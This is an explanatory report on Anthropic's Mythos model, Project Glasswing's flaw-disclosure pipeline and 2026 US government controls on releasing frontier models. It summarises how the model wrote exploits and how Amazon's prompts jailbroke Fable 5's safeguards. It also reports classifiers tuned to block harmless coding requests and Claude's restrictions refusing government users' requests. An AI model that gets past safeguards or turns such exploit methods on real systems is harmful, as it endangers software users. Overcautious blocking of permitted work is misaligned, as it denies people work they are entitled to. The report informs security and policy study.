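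That should never happen, because the acknowledged range would have to start both before the old hole and after the highest byte acknowledged so far. But the numbers wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD decides which of two numbers is later by checking which way around the circle is shorter. Suppose the numbers ran only from 0 to 15, the hole started at 3, and the highest acknowledged byte was 5. A range starting at 11 would count as later than 5, because it is six steps ahead. It would also count as earlier than 3, because it is eight steps away, and OpenBSD treats a number exactly halfway around the circle as earlier. OpenBSD checked where the range ended but not where it started, so an attacker could send a range whose start met both conditions.

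Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other bugs. The developer Simon Willison found the fix in OpenBSD's public code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were about 27 years old (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model's skill at writing exploits worried Anthropic more and was a main reason for the limited release. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, the file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes of a stranger's message into a space with room for 96. The extra bytes, up to 304, could overwrite data that controlled what the server did next. Mythos Preview wrote an attack with no human help after the first request. The attack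 needed more than 1,000 bytes and only 200 would fit, so the model split it across six messages. The last message added the attacker's key to the list of people who could log in with full control.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. The model produced working exploits 181 times, while the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over the internet, but after several thousand scans it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack.

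Outside tests support the claim about exploits. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. Epoch AI, a research group that gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also judged the model a major advance in exploit development.

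The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out in April that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper public models (*Mythos and Cybersecurity*). In June Schneier went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. That is probably too strong, because recognising a flaw that Anthropic has already described is easier than finding it in a large program. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

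### The partners

Anthropic named 11 outside partners for Project Glasswing. Nine were technology companies: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised the participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

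On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as had them.

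Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, but they worried about other systems, such as medical devices, factory controls and regional banking systems. The model had probably seen less of this code in training, so it might find few vulnerabilities in it without a specialist's guidance, which an attacker with the right expertise could provide. They wanted academics and experts in those fields to have access too. The June expansion brought in more industries, but one company was still deciding whose systems to defend first.

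### From the model to a patch

For open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, a finding goes through several steps:

1. The model reports a possible flaw, which Anthropic calls a candidate.
2. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, and rates its severity again.
3. Someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report to the software's maintainers.
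4. The maintainers write and release a patch. Anthropic normally gives them 90 days before it publishes the flaw.
5. Users install the patch.

Some findings skip the second step, because certain maintainers prefer to get unchecked reports immediately.

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on May 22. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (eWeek, 2026) recorded that day's totals for flaws of every severity. The November figures come from the dashboard Anthropic maintains (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by its other models.

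| Stage | May 22, high or critical severity | May 22, all severities | November 2, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The bottleneck is the human work of checking candidate flaws and reporting confirmed ones. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six. Even confirmed flaws could wait to be reported, because Anthropic and the firms didn't have the capacity to report all of them.

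The second limit is patching, which had become the tighter one by November. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Between May and November, reports rose by about 3,500 and patches by about 530, so the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to 4,500. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November total directly to maintainers, which spared the firms some checking but left volunteers to weed out any false alarms.

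The real backlog is somewhat smaller than those figures. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it or decide it isn't worth fixing, and many reports were recent. Still, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Even before the Mythos announcement, he was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports, many of them "really good".

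Companies need fewer steps to fix their own products. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The Glasswing partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May, but Anthropic's update did not include the total number they had patched.

These numbers suggest that 30 days, the maximum government head start under Executive Order 14409, would be enough for a well-staffed company to make real progress but not for most volunteer projects. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws maintainers had already patched. The company is nevertheless shortening its deadlines for publishing flaws. For reports from January 2027 on, it aims to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and others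 after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Unless maintainers get more help, some flaws will probably become public before a patch exists.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details. By April, maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the flaws it had found, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes that anyone can check once the details come out (Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026)). But a hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, because a mistaken report can also be hashed.

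Schneier and Lie complained in April that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but hadn't said how often the model raised false alarms. If a tool produces thousands of false alarms, many skilled people still have to sort through them.

The May update partly addressed that complaint. People had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. The company and the firms it hired produced both figures, so the update did not meet the two authors' call for independent audits.

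Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's public list of findings when the project was almost five months old. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the list showed 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Stenberg's team accepted one of the five flaws that Mythos reported in curl. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that others can find and fix a flaw while it waits to be reported.

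Anthropic's numbers made the flaws look more serious than they were, and its records were untidy. In November it lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates. But Garrity could find these problems only because the company had published a list. US intelligence agencies, by comparison, disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023 and couldn't say how many had since been patched. A state-run programme would have to publish more than the agencies usually do to be as open as Glasswing.

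### Unauthorised access in April

Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a few people in a private online chat group had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day Anthropic announced it. One was an outside contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

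The damage seems to have been small. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos Preview for hacking, and it could use the model but didn't have a copy, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the access had lasted two weeks by the time Bloomberg reported it. A foreign intelligence service that got in the same way would have had the model as soon as the defenders did, leaving them no head start.

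The group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so stricter vetting of the partners wouldn't have prevented this. Still, every additional partner adds people who could leak access. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and inferred from the incident that China must already have the model. His estimate of how many people had access is reasonable, but his claim about China is a guess. Giving government agencies access first wouldn't remove the danger, because they also use contractors, and the NSA has lost its own hacking tools.

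### What US agencies did with early access

Anthropic briefed CAISI and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, before the limited release. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urged Wall Street leaders to use the model to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Bloomberg's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

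It was awkward for agencies to use Mythos themselves. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump had then told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, but a court blocked the ban in March. Civilian departments were keen to get the model. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)).

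On April 14 Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House budget office, told Cabinet departments by email that the office was setting up protections so they could begin using Mythos. He mentioned "potentially releasing a modified version" but didn't promise access or give a date. Three days later a spokesperson said the office "is not giving access to anything to agencies" and had no policy process under way (Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies,’* (2026)). Axios reported that by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation.

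The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, apparently already had the model. Axios, which first reported this, relied on two unnamed sources and didn't establish how the agency was using it. Reuters covered the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but said it couldn't immediately verify it.

The NSA used Mythos first on its own systems, then to test Microsoft's for flaws, and then began exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Financial Times reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Its sources said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers had any part in live operations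 (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*).

Flaws in Microsoft's systems are useful for both defence and attack, so an agency that finds them has to make an equities decision, which means choosing whether to disclose them or keep them secret for its own use. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected "a real equity conversation" as soon as Anthropic announced the model (Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*). If the United States exploits a flaw in an adversary's network, Adamski said, it will also have to defend its own critical infrastructure against that flaw. Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't settle the matter, because it covers flaws Anthropic discovers, not those its customers find with the model.

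In June an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested highly secure government systems through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had found flaws within hours (Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official cautioned that this didn't mean the model could exploit them that quickly. Senator Warner's claim that Mythos "broke into" almost all classified systems goes further, but it was second-hand. The official's account is safer to rely on because it distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. Even on that account, the agencies got an early warning about flaws in some of their most sensitive systems without needing any power over who else could use the model.

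## The US government decides who gets new models, June and July 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had refused to sign an earlier version on May 21 because he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to PBS. By the end of June his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 customers. Neither action followed the order's procedure, which officials were still working out.

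### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of cyber ability and a voluntary framework around it. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that, therefore, they may not know beforehand whether a model will cross the threshold.

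Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it works with the government to choose those partners.

Some news reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), described this as vetting for up to 30 days before public release. In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, and nothing limits how long the partners then have it before the public does. If a company gave the government 30 days and its partners another 60, the public would get the model 90 days after the government did.

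Section 3 ends with a clause saying that the section can't be used as authority for a mandatory licence or clearance to release AI models. The clause doesn't forbid licensing under other authority. Section 5 gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, and it preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

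Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. US government testers had helped look for ways past Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told officials about the release date several times and nobody objected.

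Relations between Anthropic and the government were already tense. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have been more a trigger for the controls than the underlying reason for them.

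Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon. Fortune (2026) noted that another source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning.

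The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on June 12. Officials say they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, and one described the controls to Politico as "a last resort" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

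The letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This applied to its own foreign employees in the United States as well. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

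This probably doesn't apply to someone who only uses Fable 5. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to all foreigners.

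The government could argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled information, or that a rival could collect enough of them to train a copy of the model. Those arguments have some merit, but in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought existing law didn't cover that. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

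### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The company denies refusing to fix anything and says the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known.

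In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports testing weaker models and finding that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried on the single exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and it didn't say in its account whether it had pointed the other models to the right piece of code. But outsiders who looked at the evidence agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the controls. More than 100 security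 leaders signed an open letter making a similar point.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this jailbreak, but officials had a better argument about future ones. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Amazon's report had convinced them that jailbreaks giving access to more dangerous abilities were coming soon. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. But that risk is a reason to worry about every developer's strongest models, and the letter covered only Anthropic's.

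On June 26 the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. For two weeks the controls had kept the model from the defenders it was meant for. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials could decide who used it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic added a safeguard and Commerce lifted the controls.

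### GPT-5.6

Soon after the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rated Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, as competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark of exploit skills. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own.

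Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, wanted OpenAI to start by releasing its next model to a small group of customers. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff on June 25 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The public announcement the next day was milder, describing a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only saw the list. OpenAI gave access to about 20 customers, which it didn't name.

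CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the go-ahead. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That was legally correct, since no order bound OpenAI. But a week earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written publicly of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Techopedia reports second-hand that Lutnick also phoned Altman to warn against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval.

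| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts for the government | The NSA's director designates the model | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, with CAISI testing |
| When | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Three days after release | Before and during a preview |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Export licence | Request |
| Who chooses early customers | Developer and government together | Anthropic, then the government from June 26 | Government approves OpenAI's customers |
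| Effect on the public | No limit on the total wait | 19 days without Fable 5 | 13-day wait |

In both cases officials tested models and decided who could use them, but they didn't give agencies a period of exclusive use for their own missions. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what an intelligence agency does with a head start. They are also weak evidence that a short delay helps defenders. Anthropic estimated in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so 20 customers with a 13-day lead could have repaired only some of what they found.

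Companies also had no clear standard to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, argued that the administration didn't know what a company would have to do to satisfy it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding who got the newest model without any law, process or oversight.

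### The Pentagon dispute and bargaining power

Both companies gave way while publicly disagreeing with the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon helps explain why. Anthropic had refused a contract letting the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and the results conflict.

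A judge in California suspended one designation on March 26, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation, resting on an "empty invocation of national security". The Washington court refused on April 8 to pause the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). It upheld that designation two to one on September 25.

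The appeals court interpreted a 2018 law against suppliers who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the law was about hostile actors. The majority decided that a supplier could fall under the law because of what it does, whatever its motive. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

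CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that on the majority's reading, open and ordinary contract terms can make a supplier a security risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson made much the same point. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

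The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for restricting Claude too much. Three months later, the Commerce Department penalised it for restricting Fable 5 too little. The two positions are compatible, because the Pentagon was talking about use by soldiers and Commerce about use by the public. But together they meant Anthropic couldn't protect itself simply by being more or less cautious.

Speed gave the government an even greater advantage. Anthropic waited almost six months for its August ruling, while Fable 5 was offline within five hours of the letter. New models replace old ones so quickly that winning after six months may be worth little. Anthropic had also filed for a stock market listing after investors valued it at $965 billion, and Bove points out that buyers would worry that the government could switch off its products. In 1982, the government had similarly forced papers out of the San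 Diego optics symposium just by threatening to enforce doubtful export rules.

Anthropic had some leverage because agencies wanted to use its models and, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. That leverage may be partly why the controls lasted less than three weeks.

It is harder to say whether officials were punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Lin later found retaliation in the California case. But her ruling didn't concern the June letter, and the administration restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later even though it was on much better terms with OpenAI.

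### What companies did next

OpenAI accepted the government's request, though it thought the process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Altman told staff that accepting was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The Center for American Progress infers that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible, but OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. Complying was also easier for OpenAI, which only had to postpone a launch, than for Anthropic, which had to withdraw a model it had already released to hundreds of millions of people.

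Anthropic also began blocking more harmless requests. Its classifiers are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and stop it if it looks like an attempt at hacking. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic says this happened with Amazon's prompts. It had already made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users had complained.

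The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more ordinary coding and debugging requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own test showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. The change therefore probably did little to hinder attackers, while people doing legitimate work more often got a weaker model.

This pressure is hard to resist because officials are likely to hear about a successful jailbreak and unlikely to hear about a defender who gave up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier screens a million harmless requests and 100 attacks. A stricter setting that catches 99% of attacks instead of 90%, but blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%, would stop nine more attacks and block 10,000 more harmless requests. There is no direct evidence yet that other developers tightened their safeguards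 because of what happened to Fable 5. OpenAI warned that its own safeguards might block legitimate work, but didn't attribute this to the government.

On June 30, the day the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
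- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and join the order's clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

This goes well beyond the order, which concerns cyber ability and includes no request for staff or computing power. The timing suggests that Anthropic made the commitments to settle its dispute with the government, but it didn't describe them as a condition of getting Fable 5 back. It had already worked with government testers for almost two years, and days before the shutdown Amodei had called for a legal power to block unsafe models. Early access hadn't prevented the shutdown of Fable 5, so developers may reasonably conclude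 that they need officials' explicit agreement before a launch, not just a lack of objection. OpenAI seems to have obtained something close to that agreement, though the White House won't call it permission.

Amazon stood to lose from Anthropic's troubles, so its part in the shutdown doesn't look like an attack on a competitor. According to GeekWire, it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more. It also told Anthropic before it told the government, and nothing public shows that Jassy wanted the model withdrawn.

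Still, other companies have now seen a rival's flagship product become unavailable about a day after a few phone calls. A competitor with less to lose might take a minor jailbreak straight to officials, while a partner that depends on the model might keep quiet for fear of losing access. Either response would weaken coordinated disclosure, though nobody has documented either one.

As a remedy, Anthropic has proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, works for many kinds of attack, and is easy to use and find out about. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. A low score would reassure a worried tester only if officials agreed to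 consider it before acting, but the June draft was a proposal among companies.

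## Secret rules, closed test results and the flow of discovered flaws, August to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until August 1 to decide how the government would review new models. They finished on time but did not publish the framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was complete but wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On August 4 officials reviewed the final version with a group of companies. Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

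### What is known of the framework

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and that officials from several agencies will review it. The review can last up to 30 days, and the model stays in a high-security environment throughout, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access.

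Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's staff. The word might also mean government employees, because the order called for protection against insiders who misuse the government's access. A limit on company staff would stop a developer from using its best model internally for a month, while a limit on officials would mainly protect the developer's secrets.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. It works only on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers don't. American firms with open models aren't sure the exclusion helps them, and some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Firms that officials didn't brief may also stay out because they know too little about the framework,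 according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

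Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the document on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records unless an exemption applies. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing, without any oversight from Congress, which companies can release their products. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

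On October 30 the government refused to release the documents that mattered most. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of what it held back:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A draft executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed the final one. This is the only record the government identified on its legal authority for the framework.
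- Twenty-eight emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. They date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still clearing partners well after the GPT-5.6 launch.

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security information. That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August. The official implied that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean everyone would get to see it. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's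 reasons.

### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the tests and the list of trusted partners secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving similar abilities intact. The tasks could also show attackers which weaknesses the government knows about. The partner list would be useful to someone trying to steal an unreleased model, since the people who got into Mythos Preview in April included a contractor for Anthropic.

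These arguments don't apply to most of what a seven-page framework would normally contain, such as how long a review can last and who can extend it. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades export rules published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government judged a product.

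The encryption rules of the 1990s mostly support De Mooy. Software makers knew that a 40-bit key would be approved, so they could plan. But they also weakened their encryption to that level, and they couldn't predict decisions about anything stronger because the reasons for a refusal were sometimes secret. A published threshold is therefore of limited use without published reasons and deadlines. De Mooy wants both, along with an appeal and a rule that the developer can release the model if the deadline passes without a decision. Even the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s had public rules and an appeals committee.

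AI also lacks a measure as simple as key length. Earlier US proposals set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, while the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts. But De Mooy acknowledges that it is a poor indicator of danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, and cheap additional training can change what a model can do. She would use a public number only to decide which models to examine, and keep the detailed tests classified. That seems workable, though officials would examine some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

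Secrecy about the partners is harder to justify than secrecy about the tests. The government says it took the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists, which is a fair reason to withhold the names but not the criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but the public cannot check.

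### What CAISI has published since June

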